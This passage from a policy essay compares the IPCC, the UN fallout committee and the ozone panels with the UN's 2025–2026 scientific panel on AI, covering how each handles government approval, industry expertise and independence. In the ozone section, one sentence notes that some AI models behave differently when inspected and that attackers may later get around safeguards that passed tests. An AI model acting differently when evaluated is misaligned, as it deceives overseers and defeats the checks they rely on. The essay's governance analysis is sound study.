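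The IPCC responded fairly quickly for a body that needs its members' consensus. Within two years it had created an executive committee, a procedure for correcting errors, stricter rules for sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and its first conflict-of-interest policy. In Kampala, it also revised its rules on review and approval sessions (IPCC, 2011). But governments kept the power to approve text line by line, and the Berlin deletions came three years later.

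### Too cautious or too alarming

Critics accuse the IPCC of both understating and overstating climate change. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk thought that government pressure had made the IPCC cautious, and that it had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues instead that the IPCC's reports emphasise risks and play down uncertainties and good news.

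Both sides can be partly right, because they are looking at different parts of the work. Line-by-line approval favours caution, since any government can hold up a sentence it finds too strong. A summary that every oil exporter has approved is unlikely to greatly exaggerate the harm from oil. When governments approved the Sixth Assessment's final summary, Finland wanted it to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia resisted. The line did not go in, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

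The charge of alarmism is stronger against some of the scenarios that researchers feed into climate models. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, Tol (2022) points out that the scenarios with the highest emissions assume a return to coal, which cheap solar and wind power have made hard to imagine. Some would need so much coal that companies might have to mine it in Antarctica. He objects that people too often call these scenarios "business as usual". A reader who mistakes an extreme scenario for a forecast will expect too much warming, even if the scenario is described accurately.

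### Tol's case against government control

Tol, a climate economist who has written for the IPCC, thinks its deeper problem is that it cannot tell governments that their policies have failed. Governments don't much mind being told that their plans are too weak, since they can always announce better ones, but they mind much more being told that a policy they carried out did not work. He gives four cases.

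- **Scenarios.** The IPCC's scenarios assume that there will be no wars and that poor countries will catch up with rich ones. Tol thinks governments would not accept a report that projected stagnation or civil war in their own countries.
- **Costs and benefits.** For the Second Assessment, economists valued risks to life by what people would pay to avoid them, which made lives in rich countries appear to be worth more. India and others took offence, and the summary disowned the chapter. Tol adds that the three working groups now leave no natural place for studies that weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the benefits.
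- **Negotiations.** Economists had predicted since the early 1990s that talks on binding emission targets would fail. The Berlin draft summarised their work, and governments cut it. Countries gave up on such targets later the same year.
- **Results of past policies.** The Sixth Assessment largely ignored studies of what climate policies had actually cost and achieved. One of them found that 70% of households that bought a subsidised electric vehicle would have bought one anyway.

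The last case matters because the models may overestimate how much a carbon price cuts emissions. Tol compared 24 models from the Sixth Assessment's database with five studies of real carbon taxes and similar schemes. Three of the five found that each extra dollar per tonne cut emissions by about 0.12%. Of the 24 models, 21 predicted a larger effect.

Tol's evidence that governments are to blame is uneven. Governments plainly interfered over the value of life and the negotiations. But researchers build the scenarios, and the missing policy studies should have appeared in chapters, which governments do not edit line by line. Tol partly recognises this when he writes that the IPCC finds it as hard to criticise its own work as to criticise its members. He proposes giving control to the parts of government closest to universities, such as research funders or national academies. That might have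 saved the text on negotiations, but it would not help much if the same experts build the scenarios and then assess them.

An AI panel would soon face the problem Tol describes, because governments have already restricted AI and will want to hear that they were right. If the US government had to approve each line of a report, it would be very unlikely to accept a finding that its June 2026 directive against Fable 5 had prevented little harm. The Chinese government would be just as reluctant to accept a finding that Chinese models are easier to misuse.

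### How climate and AI differ

Governments, universities and space agencies collect most climate data and publish much of it, so sceptics can recalculate the temperature record themselves. In AI, companies hold much of the best evidence. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that a panel that insists on peer-reviewed research will miss the most current information, which is proprietary.

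The IPCC's rules offer a partial solution. Authors may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. An AI panel could readily adopt this rule, but it would still need companies to show the material to reviewers from many countries. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that a trusted third party, neither government nor industry, could help people share information. They cited NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which began because airlines hesitated to report directly to their regulator.

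Climate science also changes more slowly than AI. In 1979 a group of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. A climate report can therefore take years to write and remain useful for years afterwards, but an account of what AI models could do in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest.

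Climate scientists disagreed about clouds and ice sheets, but they agreed on the underlying physics, including that carbon dioxide traps heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts what a model will be able to do or how it will behave. Bengio, whom the United Nations quotes, says AI capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". An AI panel could adopt the IPCC's confidence ratings, which need only an honest judgement of the evidence, but it would seldom have good grounds for giving a likelihood such as "at least 66%".

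However, the IPCC also assesses subjects without settled theory, such as how economies respond to carbon taxes and why countries sign treaties. These subjects are closer to the questions in AI policy than atmospheric physics is. The mitigation working group covers them, and its approval meeting was more political than those of the other two groups in the same cycle. That group's experience is probably a better guide for AI than the IPCC's work on physics, which people usually have in mind when they hold up the IPCC as a model.

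AI development is also much more concentrated than carbon emissions. In Berlin, Germany tried to restore a sentence stating that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2010, but governments could not agree to include it. The United States and China together produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models that the UN AI Panel counted for 2025. A finding about "frontier developers" therefore concerns a handful of easily identified companies, each with a home government that may want to protect it. One advantage of this concentration is that an assessor needs the cooperation of far fewer firms.

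The last difference is that AI is more closely tied to national security. Climate policy affects energy supplies and trade, but some AI findings would help someone attack another country, which a better estimate of sea-level rise does not do. The IPCC publishes its drafts, review comments and replies after each report. This is an excellent practice, but an AI panel could not always follow it. For example, it should not publish a reviewer's detailed comment on how a model helped a novice make a pathogen.

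Even the IPCC depends on the goodwill of powerful states. *Strength in collaboration* reported that governments were meeting in China in February 2025 to agree the outline of the Seventh Assessment without US researchers. By the end of that year, governments had failed for two years to agree when to publish its volumes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. Some wanted more time so that smaller governments and scientists from the global South could take part, while others wanted the reports ready for a review of climate progress in 2028. Governments would probably find it even harder to agree on a timetable for AI reports.

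### Should governments sit inside an AI panel?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes creating an IPCC for AI. It argues that the IPCC suffers from groupthink, presses sceptical scientists to conform, and lets governments fill author teams with people who share their politics. It also fears that an AI panel would grow into a body that approves models before companies may sell them. Jessica Melugin, who directs its technology centre, argued on Fox News that a report written with political representatives is bound to be political. In the institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, she added that global regulation gives up too much by dwelling on risks and underestimating human ingenuity.

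The IPCC's history gives little support to the fear that an AI panel would become a licensing body, since after more than three decades the IPCC still has no authority to close power stations. Melugin's complaint about regulation is also beside the point, because a good assessment might find that a risk is small. The charge of political interference is much stronger. Stavins made it from inside the IPCC, and Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval by governments the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

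But the institute's two main complaints call for opposite remedies. Keeping politicians out of a panel gives more power to scientists, who may all think alike. Bringing in governments with different interests makes groupthink less likely but political bargaining more likely, so whoever designs the panel has to decide which danger is worse.

Hadrien Pouget thinks leaving governments out is worse. In *The Science of AI Is Too Important*, he argued that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". Pouget and colleagues developed this argument in their 2024 report, which called for scientists and member states to write the UN's AI assessment together, much as they do at the IPCC, because officials who argue over a text get to know the subject and each other. They warned that a purely technical panel under the UN might dilute its content on risk without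 gaining the legitimacy that governments confer. The UN then set up a panel whose findings do not need government approval.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke sees danger in both too much government involvement and too little, a trade-off similar to the one Cash and colleagues found in environmental advice. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

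The argument for including governments is plausible, but the IPCC is only one example. Pouget and colleagues admit that similar bodies created later have not gained the same influence, so including governments is clearly not enough to make a body influential. Approval also does not bind governments to act. Its main benefit is that governments will find it awkward to call a sentence false a year after agreeing to it.

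Tol's criticism unexpectedly gives this argument some support. He thinks government control was probably a good design in the IPCC's early years, when it still had to win political support, and became harmful only after the IPCC had succeeded. He also opposes abolishing the IPCC, because countries would then argue about the facts instead of about what to do. An AI panel still has to win political support, so by his reasoning this is when governments are most useful to it.

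Several designs lie between the IPCC's unanimity and complete separation. IPBES, the IPCC's equivalent for biodiversity, lets governments help set the scope and approve the summaries, but usually in less detail than the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council could amend an AI report only by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final text but could also approve it by a two-thirds vote.

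A two-thirds rule would stop a single country from deleting a finding. Under unanimity, the United States or China could remove any sentence about its own companies, and those are the sentences other governments most need. But if the majority outvoted the United States and China, the two could say they never agreed to the text. They are the states whose cooperation matters most, and they would have no more reason to accept the text than if independent scientists had written it.

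It therefore seems better for an AI panel to borrow the earlier steps of the IPCC's procedure and leave out the last, in which governments approve the text. Governments would help to choose the questions and comment on drafts, and the panel would publish its replies to their comments wherever that was safe. Officials would learn the subject and could challenge doubtful statements, as China did with the confidence rating in Berlin, but no government could delete a finding. The drawback is that no government would have endorsed the text.

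## Two earlier cases: nuclear fallout and the ozone layer

Governments have asked several bodies, including the IPCC, for facts that could embarrass someone powerful. In the 1950s, the countries that tested nuclear weapons also collected much of the data on fallout, the radioactive material that explosions scatter, so the fallout committee is a test of whether scientific advisers can be independent of states. In the 1980s, companies that made and used ozone-destroying chemicals knew most about what could replace those chemicals, so the ozone panels are a test of independence from companies.

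### A committee that included the testing powers

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation on 3 December 1955, after the United States proposed it. The Assembly chose 15 member countries, and each government named a scientist to represent it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which were all testing nuclear weapons, had seats. So did India, whose prime minister had called for a halt to tests, and Japan, one of whose fishing crews had fallen ill from the fallout of an American test in 1954. The other members were Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, Mexico and Sweden.

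These scientists were not independent of states. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of a 1962 US congressional hearing, lists three delegates from Argentina, all from its atomic energy commission. Australia sent the director of a government radium laboratory and a professor of zoology.

The committee had no instruments of its own and relied on what governments sent. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), the American delegate said his country had helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries and had analysed some 25,000 samples. About 20% of the reports and papers the committee received came from the United States. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) explains that the superpowers had first built such networks for military surveillance, because debris in the air could reveal a rival's test.

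India's delegate told the same meeting that a few countries had supplied most of the data, which were "grossly inadequate" for calculating world averages. He said the committee had received nothing from "a large part of the world", probably meaning mainland China, whose government had no seat at the UN. Countries also disagreed about how much strontium-90, a radioactive metal that collects in bone, had fallen in the most heavily populated latitudes. A year later, Canada and ten other countries were still asking the UN General Assembly to press states for fuller information.

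One remedy would have been to let the UN take its own measurements. The Secretary-General's report had raised the idea of an international monitoring service or laboratory, but the Soviet Union said it would distract the committee and duplicate other bodies' work. France and South Africa also opposed giving the committee new tasks. Concern about duplication was reasonable, since several UN agencies already worked on radiation. But as a result, the committee still depended on the governments whose tests it was assessing.

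### What the reports found

The committee delivered its first report in June 1958, two and a half years after its creation. It concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage. It also found that diet greatly affected people's exposure, because strontium-90 behaves like calcium in the body. Extracts in the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) estimate the average dose to bone marrow over 70 years from weapons already exploded. People who got most of their calcium from milk would receive 160 millirem, and people who got it from rice 960 millirem.

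Those doses were small compared with natural radiation. In its 1962 report, the committee estimated the natural dose to bone marrow at 122 millirem a year, or about 8,500 over 70 years, so fallout would add about 2% for the milk drinkers and 11% for the rice eaters. But the rice eaters lived mostly in Asia, where no country except the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

The estimates of illness were much less certain. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret cable to Washington from the US mission to the UN in May 1958, quoted tentative figures from a draft. On the least favourable assumptions, continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year. The sum of the high figures is about 36 times the sum of the low ones.

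The committee was fairly open about such gaps. It said it generally could not calculate doses near test sites, where people were most at risk, and that its estimates of the hazard might be too low or too high. It also released the United Nations paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), with a note that members had not had time to study and accept it. Other scientists could therefore use the method without mistaking it for an agreed finding.

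By 1962 the committee had more evidence and a more complicated account of how damage varies with dose. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter reprinted an article by Arthur Upton of Oak Ridge National Laboratory summarising the committee's second report (FAS 1962, December issue). The total genetically significant dose to present and future generations from all weapons tested up to the end of 1961 equalled less than two years of natural background radiation. The committee still urged people to avoid all unnecessary exposure, especially of large populations.

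### A vote on one paragraph

In 1958 the members disagreed most sharply over what to say about stopping tests. The Soviet Union wanted the report to call for an immediate end to them. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported that the proposal lost by ten votes to three, with India and Belgium abstaining. Only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria formed that year, voted with the Soviet Union.

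The members sometimes voted differently from their Cold War allies. India proposed stating that nuclear tests were the main current cause of rising contamination. The United States voted for this, Britain voted against it, and the Soviet Union abstained. The proposal failed in a five-to-five tie.

The text the majority accepted, which began as a Belgian draft, said that all steps to reduce people's exposure would benefit human health. It listed ending contamination by nuclear explosions and avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure among those steps. It added that controlling these sources involved decisions outside the committee's remit. Sweden's delegate said afterwards that the dispute had been about the committee's terms of reference and that members had been unanimous on the science.

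This is a good example of a finding that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It also shows that the distinction may matter little to a government with something to lose. The US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, predicted in his telegram that people would read the sentence as a call to suspend tests. He recognised that few of the facts were new and many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but he expected the UN's name to give them "world-wide attention and sanction". He advised that if Washington was moving towards a suspension, it should announce one before the report came out.

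The same telegram shows the limits of the committee's independence, since the State Department had already judged the Belgian wording the best it could get. Unlike at the IPCC, governments had no formal right to approve the text line by line, but at least one was closely following a paragraph that its scientist was still negotiating.

Governments still quoted the agreed report selectively. In the December debate, the Soviet delegate said that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage in one generation, and that the committee had found it imperative to halt contamination from tests. The American delegate stressed the wide margins of uncertainty and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Anyone could check both speeches against the report, which is some protection against misleading summaries.

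### How much the reports contributed to the test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. On 5 August 1963 the three signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They had tried for years to agree on a complete ban (National Security Archive, 2003), but the treaty allowed underground tests.

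The International Atomic Energy Agency's *UNSCEAR*, an official anniversary article, credits the committee's first two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. Historians have been more sceptical of the committee's purpose. Soraya Boudia, for example, has suggested that political leaders used expert bodies of this kind to restore public trust in nuclear energy. On that view, asking for a long scientific review also gave the countries testing nuclear weapons a way to delay a ban.

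Both accounts can be partly true. A government may commission a study to gain time and then find that the study helps its critics. But the reports alone cannot have brought about the ban, because the Soviet Union resumed testing after accepting the science in the first one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both superpowers keener on an agreement. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, but tests in the atmosphere were easier to detect from abroad, so the partial ban solved a verification problem as well as a health problem.

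Arguing for the treaty in a televised address in July 1963, President Kennedy accepted that the number of children harmed by fallout might seem small beside natural hazards, but said that this was "not a statistical issue". The committee could tell him roughly how fallout compared with natural radiation, but not whether it was acceptable for one country to impose even a small risk on another's children.

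The first report was also useful to countries without nuclear weapons. It was part of the evidence considered by lawyers from Asian and African governments when they agreed unanimously in 1964 that test explosions were an international wrong. During the drafting, Thailand had objected that the lawyers had not examined the testing states' own evidence, and Ceylon that they had not heard "the other side". The report could not fully meet those objections, but scientists from the testing states had helped to write it.

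### Separate panels for ozone science and for substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. For more than a decade DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the case for strict controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

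The protocol also requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel examines how much ozone the atmosphere is losing and why. Its members come mostly from universities and public research agencies, and governments do not approve its reports line by line. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines whether users can do without a chemical, how soon, and at what cost. A third panel covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment.

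The technology panel and its committees include many engineers and managers from industry, who serve as individuals. The main argument for including them is that they know things that aren't in journals. For example, an atmospheric chemist who can measure CFCs in the air may not know whether a factory can clean circuit boards without them.

Companies also have different interests. A company that makes CFCs wants to keep selling them, but an electronics company that uses them to clean circuit boards only wants the boards clean. In 1988 AT&T helped introduce a cleaning agent, derived partly from citrus peel, that replaced a CFC in some of this work. Other companies could try it on their own boards and measure the residue. An expert who claimed that no substitute existed therefore risked being contradicted by a colleague whose company already used one.

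Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, gives these technical committees much of the credit for the protocol's success. Experts had a reason to join because they learned about alternatives their own companies needed, and they took that knowledge back to work. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

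The panels were only one reason companies changed their position. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific review led by NASA found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica. It also expected to sell the replacements. The scientific panel was separate from the technology panel, which was valuable because companies that might gain or lose from a faster phase-out did not control the findings on how badly it was needed.

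### Who could keep using a banned chemical

The protocol's members can exempt "essential" uses of a chemical from a ban. They agreed in 1992 that a use was essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Users also had to limit emissions and draw on recycled stocks first. A government applies for an exemption, the technology panel and one of its committees evaluate the application, and the members decide.

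The procedure could be strict. When governments asked to keep making halons, gases that put out fires, the panel recommended no exemptions for 1994, and the treaty's members agreed. Users relied on existing stocks and recycled gas. CFC inhalers for asthma were harder to replace because manufacturers had to develop and test versions with new propellants, and some countries received exemptions for them for about two decades.

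The procedure worked much less well for methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Rich countries had agreed to end most uses by 2005, with exemptions for "critical" uses. Applicants had to show that no feasible alternative existed and that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption". Market disruption is a looser test than a threat to health or safety, and it depends on prices and profits as well as chemistry.

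For 2005, the United States initially asked for 39% of the amount it had used in 1991. Environmental groups said that growers were exaggerating their difficulties, while growers replied that other treatments cost more or failed on their soils. At a special meeting in March 2004, the members allowed 35%, with new production limited to 30% of the 1991 amount. The production limit for 2004 had also been 30%, so it did not fall in 2005, when the ban was supposed to take effect.

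Applicants complained that the reasoning of the committee judging their applications was hard to follow, and environmental groups were suspicious of its members' links to the pesticide business. American companies held large stocks of the gas, and the US government at first treated the size of those stocks as confidential. In 2004 the parties to the protocol told the committee to explain its recommendations more fully and to publish its members' interests every year.

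Better disclosure was sensible but could not have resolved the whole dispute. Experts can estimate that a substitute would cut a strawberry grower's profit by a tenth, but their expertise cannot determine whether that is an acceptable loss. Governments had written a vague test and left a technical committee to apply it. The exemptions shrank as alternatives improved, and by 2016 the American one was about 1% of the 1991 level.

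### What the ozone panels achieved and missed

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the protocol originally covered. The Scientific Assessment Panel estimated in 2022 that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic and around 2040 over most of the world. The panels contributed to this progress, as did the treaty's trade rules and its fund for poorer countries.

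The drawbacks included years of extra methyl bromide use and a new environmental problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut these until 2016. Established companies could also be too pessimistic about alternatives they did not sell. When Greenpeace and a struggling East German manufacturer introduced a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons in the early 1990s, larger German manufacturers warned that it was a fire hazard, but they were soon selling similar models. A technology panel that recruited only from the largest companies would probably have agreed with their warning.

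Independent measurement remained important after the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists discovered this from air samples taken in Hawaii and South Korea, since neither the producers nor their government had disclosed it.

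### Fallout, CFCs and unreleased models

Scientists in the 1950s could detect a bomb test without visiting the site, just as Montzka could detect an illegal factory. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* describes signs of testing in mothers' milk and in children's teeth and bones. Any country with a decent laboratory could have caught a government that understated its fallout. Because the radiation committee's members were government representatives, the risk of being caught probably protected the committee at least as much as its rules did.

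Countries could detect nuclear tests by sampling the air, but they can't learn what an unreleased AI model can do that way. An American and a Chinese expert on the same panel would each have a reason to look for errors in the evidence from the other's country, as experts from rival states did in 1958. But neither could find a dangerous result that a company had never disclosed. Including experts from rival states is therefore more promising for assessing models that anyone can download and incidents that leave traces on other people's computers.

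An AI assessment body could divide its work as the ozone panels did. Company engineers could advise on whether developers can log everything an AI agent does, what that would cost and how much it would slow the agent down. Scientists without a stake in the companies would judge how dangerous the agents are. It would make sense to recruit engineers from banks and hospitals too, because businesses that use AI want it to be safe and do not profit from selling it.

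The division would be harder to maintain for AI. Ozone scientists could study the damage without DuPont's help, but a panel on AI's dangers that excluded company staff would still need a way to get the companies' data and question staff about it.

It is also easier to tell whether a substitute chemical works than whether an AI safeguard does. Engineers can check whether the chemical has cleaned a circuit board, and the board does not behave differently when inspected, as some AI models do. An AI safeguard that passes every test may fail a month later, when an attacker finds a new way around it. Most AI developers also could not do what DuPont did and sell a replacement, because a company that has to withdraw its best model may have only a weaker one to offer.

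A dispute over whether an AI safeguard is feasible would probably resemble the one over methyl bromide more than the one over CFC solvents, because the costs would vary from user to user and the companies asking for leniency would supply most of the figures. Governments could reduce these problems by deciding in advance how much cost is acceptable, and by requiring any company that calls a safeguard impractical to show the results of trying it.

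## How states created, appointed and received the UN panel on AI

Governments controlled the fallout committee more tightly than they did the ozone scientists. In 2025, UN member states spent seven months arguing about how close an AI panel should be to governments.

The proposal came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. Member states accepted both ideas that same month, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). They did so in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The compact called the panel independent but left open who would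 choose its members and whether governments would guide its work.

### Whether governments should sit on the panel

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), described a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee nominations. The experts would also look ahead and give early warning of fast-moving technologies.

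Developing countries wanted a panel much closer to the IPCC. On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of 134 countries that Oweke had represented, proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. The group "strongly" rejected a selection committee because states would elect the panel's leaders themselves. It argued that only a structure with separate roles for states and scientists could balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

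According to Oweke, richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. He says developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give guidance on administration and governance. A plenary of governments with an elected bureau would have been a stronger link than that, though developing countries may have lowered their demands during the talks.

There were good reasons both for and against giving governments seats in a plenary. A seat would have given a country with no AI companies and no testing institute a way to make experts study its problems, and such a country has few others. But the Berlin meeting of the IPCC had shown how much governments can change a text when they have seats. The negotiators tried three designs before reaching agreement.

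| Draft | Who would choose the experts | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts | The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to the experts' reports |
| May 2025 | A committee of 20, half of them nominated and elected by states, would appoint 40 experts | A "Plenary on AI" of member states would meet twice a year and give the panel its views |
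| June 2025 | The Secretary-General would propose a "closed list" of 40 for the Assembly to appoint | The Assembly would discuss the panel's work with it once a year |
| August 2025 (final) | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | The Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year |

*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, from CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy, describes the March draft. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the May draft, which gave states the most control. Within three weeks, both the plenary and the appointment committee had been removed from the text.

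States then bargained over membership. The UN General Assembly's second June draft allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The 17 July draft replaced this with a limit of two from the same employer or other affiliation, and dropped a promise to give "due consideration" to experts whom governments nominated. The final text restored the promise and included both limits. Negotiators also strengthened the rule on conflicts of interest. The first June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but every later version required them to.

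Governments decide the IPCC's rules for preparing reports, handling conflicts and reaching decisions. For the AI panel, Oweke writes, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency", which left the 40 experts to write their own rules. The panel therefore owes some of its freedom to this disagreement, and that freedom is less secure because many of the states that accepted it had wanted something else.

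### The terms of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly gave the panel these terms:

- **Mandate.** The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.
- **Scope.** Its work covers only the non-military domain.
- **Members.** Forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
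- **Leaders.** The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- **Reporting.** The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views.
- **Renewal.** States may decide whether the panel's terms continue when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

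The nationality limit gives the United States and China at most two seats each, the same as any other country. That is very few for the two countries that produce most of the leading models, but it makes it harder to call the panel an American or Chinese project. The limit is based on citizenship, not employer, so a citizen of a third country can join while working for an American company.

The military exclusion is hard to apply when an ability has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or an army exploit them. The panel may assess the ability, but it would probably have to exclude the army's use of it. In the dispute over Fable 5, the panel could have reviewed evidence on whether the safeguards worked, but it would have had a much weaker case for assessing Washington's fear that foreign military intelligence would get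 the model.

The final text also left out the early warnings that the February outline had included. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nevertheless describes itself as an "early-warning system", and it can issue warnings in the briefs it has the right to publish on subjects of its choice.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities, notably building poorer countries' capacity and giving them a meaningful part in AI processes. The United States did not ask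 for a vote on the panel, although at the same meeting it asked for one on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

### Forty names and a single vote

Experts could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and Guterres chose 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups.

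On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, appointing the 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The remaining 72 member states cast no vote, which often means only that a delegate was absent.

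Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. He said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because states voted once on the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against one name, so it abstained.

The Assembly votes on the whole list of candidates, so states cannot remove a single scientist for having embarrassed them. But this gives a great deal of power to the Secretary-General, who decides which names the Assembly sees. The members' terms end in February 2029, so Guterres's successor will presumably draw up the next list.

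### The American objection

The United States had requested the recorded vote. Its representative said that, "with sovereignty in mind", it strongly objected to the panel "as currently constituted". The United Nations reports that she called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

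The charge of overreach is legally weak. The UN Charter directs the Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, and a review of AI research easily fits that description. The United States itself proposed the radiation committee in 1955. In March 2024, under President Biden, it led the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI.

The argument about priorities is better, because Guterres has complained that members do not always pay their contributions in full and on time, and an organisation that cannot count on its income has reason to take on less. But the resolution directed him to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, so ending the panel would probably free little money for peacekeeping.

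The panel cannot regulate anything itself, but its findings could lead others to do so, as the ozone panels' findings did. A government that opposes global rules on AI therefore has a reason to oppose the panel even if it does not dispute the science. Guterres gave such governments more reason to worry on the day the first report came out. According to the United Nations, he told governments "do not wait" and warned that they would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules. He then left the room before the co-chairs presented their findings, out of respect for the panel's independence, but a listener in Washington could understandably still have taken his appeal and the findings as one message.

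### What other governments asked for

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and repeated the group's demand for international frameworks that fairly include developing countries. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called on the members to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence.

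Britain's representative urged the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. The resolution did not cover any of this, so publishing the procedures would give outsiders some rules to hold the panel to.

States had a second chance to make requests on 19 June, when the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly. The United Nations' transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), shows that the requests differed widely. The Group of 77 asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". It also asked how to finance AI in poorer countries, transfer technology to them and lower intellectual property barriers. India formally supported the group's statement but asked the panel to avoid "policy prescription" and to give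 opportunities as much attention as risks. The Arab Group insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy.

The EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including children, labour markets, cybersecurity and the environment. It also asked how the panel dealt with conflicts of interest, given many members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes, and how a report would show any disagreement among its authors.

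Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. Ressa told the delegates that making policy was "your job", but also appealed to them to have the courage to act.

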